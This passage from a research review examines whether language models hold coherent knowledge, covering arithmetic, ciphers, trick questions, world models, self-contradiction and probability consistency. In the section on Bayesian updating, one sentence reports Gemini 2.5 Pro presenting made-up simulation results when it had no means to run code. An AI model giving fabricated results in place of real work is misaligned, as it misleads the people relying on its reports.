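About one column in five is borderline, so a 100-digit problem has about 20. If p is 1%, the model would get 99% of borderline columns right but only 82% of 100-digit problems. That looks like a mostly general procedure with occasional slips, since a model that had only memorised short sums would do far worse. Bie and colleagues are right that the models have not found a reliable way to add, but these slips don't show that the models aren't adding.

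When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run computer code, its accuracy no longer dropped significantly with length. Its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. Writing out the steps can also help, depending on how a model was trained. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 at successive stages of chat training. After reinforcement learning, writing out the steps raised the model's accuracy by 6.2 points on problems it finished both with and without them. Earlier versions did not gain significantly from their own steps, but did better when given the final version's steps.

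Dalton also found that probes could read the carries from the model's activations, but changing those activations rarely changed the answer in the way a different carry would. The best method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test cases. Either the model does not use carries in the form that the probes detect, or the methods failed to change them properly.

Models do short sums by combining partial methods that together behave much like a rule, and long sums by following something close to the school method but making mistakes in applying it. We have no good reason to say that they lack arithmetical knowledge in either case.

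### Tests of dependence on familiar wording

Models might also solve problems by recognising familiar text. McCoy and colleagues tested this with ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding is equally easy whatever the message says. One test message decodes to "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on". Most people would expect "thinking" there, but a model that applies the rule to each letter should produce "thanking".

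When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to drift towards likely sentences, including well-known sayings. Their answers strayed further from the message when the shift was one that is rare in ordinary text. Some of GPT-4's wrong answers were about decryption and ciphers, topics that came from the instructions rather than the coded text. This is good evidence that these 2023 models, though not necessarily current ones, had only partly learned to decode and filled the gaps with probable text.

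Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems from a popular test and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Their paper, GSM-Symbolic, reported lower accuracy on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. Using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, they found a significant change in only eight. For five of these, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. Some of the models therefore had trouble with harder arithmetic rather than unfamiliar wording.

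A non-significant result does not rule out a real drop. With only 100 original problems, chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by about four points, so the test could easily miss a small effect. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat another part of GSM-Symbolic, in which adding one irrelevant clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. Their results therefore undermine the general claim about reasoning, but not the finding that irrelevant details can mislead a model.

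*Alice in Wonderland* (2024) used a shorter problem: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The paper's subtitle describes the result as "complete reasoning breakdown" in the leading models of the time. But the same models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. They could work out that Alice was a girl and add her to her sisters, so their problem was that they couldn't reliably take the brother's point of view.

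Newer models handle rewording better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 prompts made from the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic used. The stronger models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled paraphrases, typing errors and changes of layout well. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. These failures are weak evidence of poor reasoning, because a model may have learned to obey such orders.

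A more telling weakness is that all four models tended to calculate an answer to problems with an impossible premise instead of objecting. They reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing, so they could evidently recognise some unanswerable questions but did not apply the same check to every kind.

### A trick question about a car wash

One of the best-known trick questions of 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post whose author tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking. *BrainBench* (2026) describes a test by the company Opper AI in which most of the 53 models also recommended walking.

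*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience. The stated distance suggests a familiar question about short trips, and this outweighs the unstated requirement to bring the car. The oddness of the question may add to the effect, because people rarely need to ask whether to take their car to a car wash.

The models almost certainly have the knowledge that a car wash requires a car. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short prompt that told it to reason in a fixed series of steps. In all 100 trials, it recommended driving to the car wash and mentioned that the car had to be there. When a longer prompt included the same instructions, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version and in six of 20 with another.

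With the second long prompt, the model mentioned that the car had to be there in seven of the 20 replies, but only two of those seven recommended driving. A program scored the replies by searching for set phrases, so it may have misread a few. If the scores are right, stating the relevant fact was not enough to produce the right advice.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested models trained to think on puzzles that become longer without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves:

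| Disks | Moves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. Giving them the steps of a solution method made no meaningful difference, which the researchers saw as a sign of a basic failure to carry out logical steps. The models also wrote less once a puzzle exceeded their limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions the possibility that they recognised the task as too long and reduced their effort.

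*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that small errors add up over a long answer, as they do with carries. If one mistaken token ruins a solution of 10,000 tokens, a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect answer, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has almost no chance. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly as answers get longer, even if the error rate per token is small and constant. The calculation assumes that a model never notices and corrects its mistakes, so the problem is probably smaller for models that think.

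The *Comment* also found a mistake in the study. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers counted every failure on these versions against the models. The *Comment* says this penalised models for correctly recognising an impossible task. Some models may have recognised it, but Golsefid's results give us reason to doubt that models usually notice an impossible premise.

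The Apple researchers responded by restricting their analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Neither the length of the answer nor the impossible versions can explain those failures. Models also failed earlier on another puzzle, Checker Jumping, than on the Tower of Hanoi, although Checker Jumping takes fewer moves.

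The critics are therefore right about the impossible puzzles and partly right about the long ones, but their objections don't explain the failures on short puzzles. Those failures show that models from early 2025 had trouble keeping track of certain constraints. The same models solved smaller versions of the puzzles, so the failures aren't evidence that thinking is an illusion. A useful further test would be to have the models write a program that prints the moves, because they could then show that they know the method without having to execute thousands of steps correctly.

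### Good directions without a good map

The taxi model mentioned at the start of this report is more directly relevant to coherence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes and a third from random walks. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

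To test whether the models had an accurate map, the researchers compared pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers call the extent to which it does this compression, with a perfect score of 1. They also forced the models to take detours. They reconstructed the map with the non-existent streets from the random-walk model's routes. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map was much more accurate, so they concluded that the model's errors reflected an incoherent picture of the city.

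Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined these models' activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion about the model trained on random walks. The table combines results from the two studies. Its last row gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time.

| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
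|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Intersections identified in the activations | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |

The random-walk model had an accurate map and used it. When Beckmann and colleagues changed its activations to those for a different intersection, it usually chose a turn that would be right from there. Its errors came from losing track of its position. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. When a journey was already long but still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakened. The pattern for another intersection could then dominate, and the model would make a turn that was legal there but not at its actual position.

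This also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had correctly located the shared intersection in every pair, including 94 that failed the test. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Because this only partly fixed the errors, the model may have faults other than losing track of its position.

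Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest routes. Those models gave excellent directions but had poor representations of most intersections, and a few detours were enough to make them fail. The evidence is still mixed, because the researchers' own probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. That figure is an average over positions in the test routes, so busy intersections may have counted for more.

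We can learn little about ChatGPT's knowledge of Manhattan from a model trained only on sequences of turns, but we can learn what to expect from this general kind of training. A model's answers can be better or worse than we would expect from the accuracy of its internal map.

Vafa and colleagues also tested chat models directly, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it was much less consistent when different clues described the same seating. Suppose one set of clues puts A in seat 1 and B in seat 2, and another puts A in seat 1 and C in seat 3. Both leave only the order A, B, C, so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after each. GPT-4's compression score, which measures this consistency, was only 0.21, and the other seven models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. The models were therefore inconsistent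 in judging which statements were still possible. They may still have represented the seating correctly, since the taxi results show that a model can fail this kind of test while representing the situation correctly.

### How expert results and simple failures can coexist

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A year earlier, as Bie and colleagues point out, models that could win medals at international mathematics competitions were failing at long addition.

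This combination would be strange in a person, because people learn arithmetic first and build the rest of mathematics on it. A model does not learn in that order, and it encounters the two tasks under very different conditions.

The most important difference is checking. Someone who asks a chatbot to count letters usually gets a single attempt with no check. Suppose instead that a model is writing a proof with 10,000 steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, its chance of a flawless proof is practically zero. If a program rejects every wrong step and the model can try each step up to ten times, the chance of completing the proof rises to about 99.9999%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps are not, and it leaves out the need to find the right approach to a hard proof. But it shows how a system that often makes mistakes can still produce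 a perfect result.

Tokenization also helps explain why a model can do advanced mathematics but miscount letters, since a proof rarely depends on how many Rs a word contains. Any long sums in a proof can be done by a computer. A fast voice model has far less time to work than a system devoted to one famous problem, and it may also be a weaker model. Developers have put much effort into training models on mathematics, where a program can often check whether an answer is right.

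The proof is strong evidence against the claim that language models have no coherent knowledge of any subject. Lean rejects steps that do not follow, but it does not supply ideas, so those had to come from Claude and Alpöge. The proof is weaker evidence of how coherent Claude is without help, since Lean would have rejected any steps that did not fit together.

A model's failure to count the letters in a word is equally limited evidence. If a person could not count the letters in "strawberry", we would doubt their ability to do algebra, because the two abilities go together in people. Models' abilities are not linked in the same way, so a model's failure at one task is much weaker evidence about its ability at the other.

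## Whether a model's answers agree with one another

A contradiction between a model's answers is more direct evidence of incoherence than a false answer is, because a model can be wrong and still be coherent. For example, it might consistently describe the American actor Harry Shearer as British. But if it answers that whales are fish in one conversation and that they are not fish in another, the answers conflict, and we can tell this without knowing anything about whales.

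Contradictions also set a minimum for a model's error rate. At least one of two contradictory answers must be false, so a model that contradicts itself on 30% of question pairs gets at least 15% of the answers wrong. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however, because a model that never contradicts itself could be wrong every time.

Some contradictions arise by chance, and the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday may be an example. Researchers need either many answers or the probabilities the model assigns to them to detect incoherence.

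### How researchers measure agreement

Consistency across paraphrases means giving the same answer however a question is worded. A model lacks it if it answers "Oasis" to one wording of the Boardwalk question and "The Stone Roses" to another.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, use a variant of this test that leaves the question itself alone and puts an irrelevant sentence in front of it. For example, they asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, with and without the remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers under each condition and calculated:

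consistency = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

The distance runs from 0, when both conditions produce the same mix of answers, to 1. Random variation that is the same in both conditions does not increase the distance.

Across 16 models, consistent answers were more likely to be right. Consistency separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.92 on school arithmetic and 0.82 on SimpleQA Verified. The AUC was only 0.60 on high-school statistics, where the models gave many wrong answers that stayed the same whatever came before the question.

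Consistency between generating and judging means that a model accepts its own answers when it sees them again. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude failed to do this. Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and correctly answered that they are third cousins. When the researchers showed Claude the question and answer again, it contradicted itself by rejecting the answer.

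A model's probabilities are consistent if they obey the probability axioms. Suppose that exactly one of two teams will win, and a model gives one team a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. By those figures, a ticket that pays 1 if the first team wins is worth 0.60, and a similar ticket for the second team is worth 0.50. Someone who buys both at those prices pays 1.10 and gets back 1, whoever wins. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use this example in *From Prompts to Posteriors* and point out that a Dutch book is possible exactly when the probabilities break one of the axioms.

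The axioms also rule out subtler mistakes, such as judging a film more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than to score at least 90%. Every film that scores at least 95% also scores at least 90%, so the first outcome cannot be more likely.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues begin the best-known study of self-contradiction by asking why a few exam questions are enough to show that a student understands what a haiku is. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

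They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept marks each possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A minimal set of questions S is a *keystone* if the following holds for every interpretation f that people actually have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model that answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend. If models can do this, passing an exam designed for people does not show that they understand the subject.

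For their main test, the researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined these concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples were genuine, generate examples under certain constraints, and edit examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. The table covers only the concepts that each model had defined correctly.

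| Model | Classifying, published score | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
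| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| **Overall** | **0.55** | **27.5%** | **40%** | **40%** |

The published classification score is twice the error rate. A model that guessed would get half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate to make a score of 1 correspond to guessing. The overall score of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. The researchers did not double the figures for generating and editing.

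These errors could have come from a mistaken but consistent idea of each concept, or from conflicting ideas of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. They doubled the scores from this test too.

| Model | Published score | Share of cases in which the model contradicted itself |
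|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 9.5% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, but it got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Its mistakes look mostly consistent, while GPT-4o's seem more likely to come from conflicting ideas. The comparison is rough because the generation tasks had constraints that the self-contradiction test lacked.

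### Objections to the potemkin study

The argument about exams assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Many students memorise definitions that they cannot use, so passing a keystone of one definition does not guarantee understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by simulating stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. They found that models that passed these did only slightly better on ten further questions.

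We still have no human error rate to compare with the models'. The researchers checked only by inspection that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. Some items may be hard or debatable. The examples for the psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and even the experts who labelled them could reasonably disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias. Rhyme depends on sound, which these models learned about mainly from text, so a model could understand what a slant rhyme is and still misjudge a pair of words, much as it can understand counting and still miscount letters.

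These objections don't apply to the self-contradiction scores, which don't depend on how people learn concepts or on anyone's labels. GPT-4o contradicted its own examples about a third of the time, compared with half of the time for random guessing. This is good evidence that it applied many of these concepts inconsistently, but poor evidence about language models in general, because o3-mini contradicted itself in only 1.5% of cases on the same test. All of the models tested are also from early 2025 or before.

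A further experiment in the same study makes it harder to rank models by coherence. The nine models answered questions from a standard exam. For each question a model got right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. To catch models that approved of everything, the researchers also had them write and grade slightly wrong answers. Overall, the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases (a published score of 0.62). Claude and GPT-4o, which had contradicted themselves most about the 32 concepts, were among the best here, at 18% and 23%. Gemini, which had rarely contradicted itself, had the worst result at 43%.

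Part of the explanation may be that each model wrote its own questions, and a model that writes harder ones is more likely to make mistakes. The grading test also counts a model as failing when it gives a wrong answer and then marks it as wrong. The model has contradicted itself, but we would prefer that to it repeating the mistake.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Instead of looking for contradictions between pairs of answers, we can ask whether a single underlying estimate explains a large number of them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by giving nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains:

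- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and blood pressure
- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf, given the transcript so far
- which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average response

Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was an open question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four versions of the choice in three ways. For example:

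- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%.
- Accept a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.
- Decide whether to screen if missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy person.

These choices are equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains an average of 9p − (1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 10%. With a gain of r points instead of nine, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that thinks the patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease should therefore accept the two bets with the larger gains, decline the other two, and make the equivalent choices in the other versions.

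They then assumed that the model has a single degree of belief z about each case, between 0 and 1, and that z affects each decision j as follows:

log-odds of choosing to act = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z)

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case, and βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. This restriction matters because a flexible enough formula could make one number fit almost any behaviour.

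They estimated the constants from some of the cases and tested the predictions on cases they had held back. For each of these, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions alone to predict the likelihood answers. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case, or allowing more complicated curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

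For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even for domains or kinds of decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants. These models' stated probabilities also summarised their behaviour well, with a single stated probability giving more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Weaker models were sensitive to how a choice was presented, and often required a higher probability before acting if it was a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail. The weaker models' answers still rose and fell with a common estimate, but the models did not convert that estimate into decisions as the instructions required.

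### What a single estimate leaves out

All of these unknowns have yes-or-no answers, which one number can summarise, unlike a map of Manhattan or the concept of a sonnet. The prompts also supplied the facts about each case, so the results show more about how a model forms a judgment from evidence than about how well the facts in its parameters fit together.

Coherent beliefs can also be false. If a model wrongly thought that kidney disease mainly affects the young, it could rank every patient in the wrong order and still have a concordance of 0.95, because concordance compares its answers only with each other. A simple program that calculated a risk score from the patient's age and applied the stated threshold would have an even higher concordance. High concordance shows that a model uses a stable estimate, but not that the estimate is accurate or draws on much knowledge.

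The estimate also depends on the reasoning the model happens to write before giving it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same model can therefore reach different estimates in different conversations, while staying fairly consistent within each one.

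A model that decides consistently may also give an inconsistent account of its reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted its new ones 80% of the time. But the attribute the model named as most important had the most weight in the formula only 61% of the time. Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which also got a fifth of the choices wrong. Still, the models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models gave symmetry as their main reason in only 0.3% of cases.

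### Probabilities that do not add up

None of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked how likely it was that a patient did *not* have kidney disease. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested both a claim and its negation. Many of their questions were about two sentences, with three possible labels: the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, with thinking switched off, whether a given label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The model's probabilities that the label applied and that it did not should add up to 1.

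The model's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.29 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" for both. On average, it gave a probability of 0.11 that the second sentence followed from the first and only 0.42 that it did not.

When Li and colleagues asked the same model to write its probabilities out, the average discrepancy fell to 0.12 and the bias reversed, with the model now favouring "yes" for both statements in 47 pairs and "no" for both in only 10. Some of the incoherence must therefore come from the way the researchers obtained the probabilities, but not all of it can, because the probabilities were incoherent under both methods.

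They also tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation were off by only 0.06, but when they asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. People also tend to give probabilities that total more than 1 when they judge three or more possibilities separately. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71.

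Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they found a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and axiom. When they asked the same questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. These rates don't measure the size of the inconsistencies, since even probabilities of 0.60 and 0.41 for two mutually exclusive outcomes allow a Dutch book.

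They conclude that the models can apply the axioms but do not use the same probabilities from one chat to the next. Within a single chat, a model can see that it has just given one team a 60% chance and work out that the other should get 40%. It may be adjusting the second answer to match the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that the two were consistent beforehand. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model had to choose a secret target, which was not written in the chat, and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Its choice tended to shift as the game went on.

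### Changing a probability in the light of evidence

Coherence also governs how probabilities should change with new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the odds of rain were even, and a wet pavement is three times as likely after rain as without it, seeing a wet pavement should raise the odds of rain to three to one, a probability of 75%.

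Filbry and colleagues tested this with the game of 20 Questions and with questions about invented proteins, where the prompt gave all the necessary probabilities. When the models answered without thinking first, all five drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. With thinking, the three newer models got the protein probabilities almost exactly right. A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but had no way to run it, and reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

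Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to use evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian changes, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the models' own probabilities misrepresent the world.

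A model can depart from Bayes' rule, and so be incoherent, without becoming less reliable. Suppose a model estimates that a medical test is right 99% of the time, when it is really right 80% of the time. If half of the patients are ill, Bayes' rule would have the model raise its probability that a patient is ill from 50% to 99% after a positive result, when the correct figure is 80%. A model that limits how far it updates on any one piece of evidence might stop at 85%, which is inconsistent with its own estimate of the test's accuracy but much closer to the truth.

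### A paradox about belief

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from four families on such sentences in *Assertion and Belief*. The models mostly judged them as people do, less sensible than an ordinary sentence but more sensible than a plain contradiction.

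The models accepted the same sentence much more often when the speaker, Robin, was reading a line from a worksheet aloud and then adding her own comment. With thinking, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence. The models were therefore not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

The researchers then looked for inconsistencies between two kinds of judgment. They described Robin's situation and asked the models what she might say, and separately gave the models her words and asked what situation she might be in. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but does not believe it, like a visitor who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk but still expects it to give way. Many of the models judged that she would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when given a sentence of this kind, the same models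 judged that Robin might be in that situation.

Thinking made this kind of mismatch more common. The rate ranged from 2% to 34% across the model families without thinking, and from 27% to 58% with it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore or applied a remembered rule about his paradox, which suggests they recalled a fact about such sentences instead of working out what the speaker must have in mind.

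These mismatches may overstate the incoherence, because the researchers reduced the models' ratings to "possible" and "not possible". Suppose Robin would say the odd sentence 2% of the time when she distrusts good evidence, and 0.1% of the time in each of 11 other equally likely situations. It would be reasonable to judge that she would not say it in any of these 12 situations. But if she does say it, the probability that she distrusts good evidence is 0.02 / (0.02 + 11 × 0.001), or about 65%, so it would also be correct to judge that she probably does. Comparing the original ratings would show how many mismatches remain.

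### Whether the results conflict

Smolin and Wilder found highly coherent answers and Li and colleagues found incoherent ones, but both results could be true of the same model. The table gives invented probabilities for three patients.

| Patient | Has kidney disease | Does not have kidney disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

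Every sum is below 1, so the model violates the probability axioms each time. But the higher the probability it gives the disease, the lower the probability it gives the disease's absence, so one underlying estimate per patient would order both columns correctly and give a perfect concordance of 1. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory, between beliefs that explain a person's or a model's decisions and beliefs that form a valid set of probabilities. Smolin and Wilder tested mainly for the first kind, and Li and colleagues for the second.

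The tests also differed in whether the models could reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder's prompts told them to reason before every answer, while Li and colleagues switched thinking off. But reasoning does not remove disagreements between separate chats, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is trained to think and still produced Dutch books across them. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning suggests that this happens because the reasoning in each chat can make sense by itself even when the answers don't fit together. For example, a model might reason its way to 60% for one team in one chat and 50% for the other team in another.

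If this is the main cause, averaging the probabilities from many chats should remove most of the Dutch books, but it will not correct systematic biases. When Li and colleagues averaged two sets of Jev's answers, the average discrepancy fell only from 0.064 to 0.063. Disagreements between chats are the closest match to the problem Marcus complained about, Shearer's changing nationality.

Disagreement between a model's stated beliefs and its actions is harder to explain away. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports that models often place bets on prediction markets that don't match their stated beliefs, and sometimes bet in the opposite direction.

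In Smolin and Wilder's study, the strongest models placed bets that fitted their stated probabilities well. The study used newer models than the prediction-market study and a different kind of question. Prediction markets concern open questions about the world, while Smolin and Wilder supplied the evidence in the prompt. Running the newer models on the market questions would show which difference matters.

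Most of the evidence suggests that coherence improves with capability. Smolin and Wilder's concordance scores rose with the models' general ability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models also follow Bayes' rule more closely, so the improvement does not come only from chat training or thinking before answering. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

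Wu and colleagues compared 26 models by release date and found that newer ones were also less affected by irrelevant sentences. They made this comparison only on the high-school statistics questions, where consistency had little to do with accuracy, so it shows that answers have become steadier but not that they have become more accurate. The trend has exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model, still rejected many statements along with their negations, and thinking increased the mismatches over Moore's paradox.

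A more decisive test would add negated questions to Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts and ask the same models every question about the same cases, in one chat and in separate chats, with thinking on and off. This would show how much of the remaining incoherence comes from the models' estimates and how much from the way they turn an estimate into an answer.

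## Whether a system that errs this way can be said to know

GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. People who agree on what the model did can still disagree about whether it knows how Cruise and Pfeiffer are related, because they have different ideas of what knowing requires.

### The argument from error, step by step

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and knowledge. They summarise the argument they oppose as follows: genuine beliefs and knowledge are fairly consistent and respond to reality, models' outputs often aren't and don't, and so models have no genuine beliefs or knowledge. A longer version makes it easier to see where people disagree:

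1. A system that knows a fact answers questions about it correctly and consistently, unless some obstacle other than ignorance prevents it.
2. Language models often give wrong or conflicting answers about a fact.
3. In these cases there is no obstacle other than ignorance.
4. Therefore, the models do not know these facts.
5. The process that produces the wrong answers also produces the right ones, and it only imitates knowledge.
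6. Therefore, the models do not know the facts they get right either.

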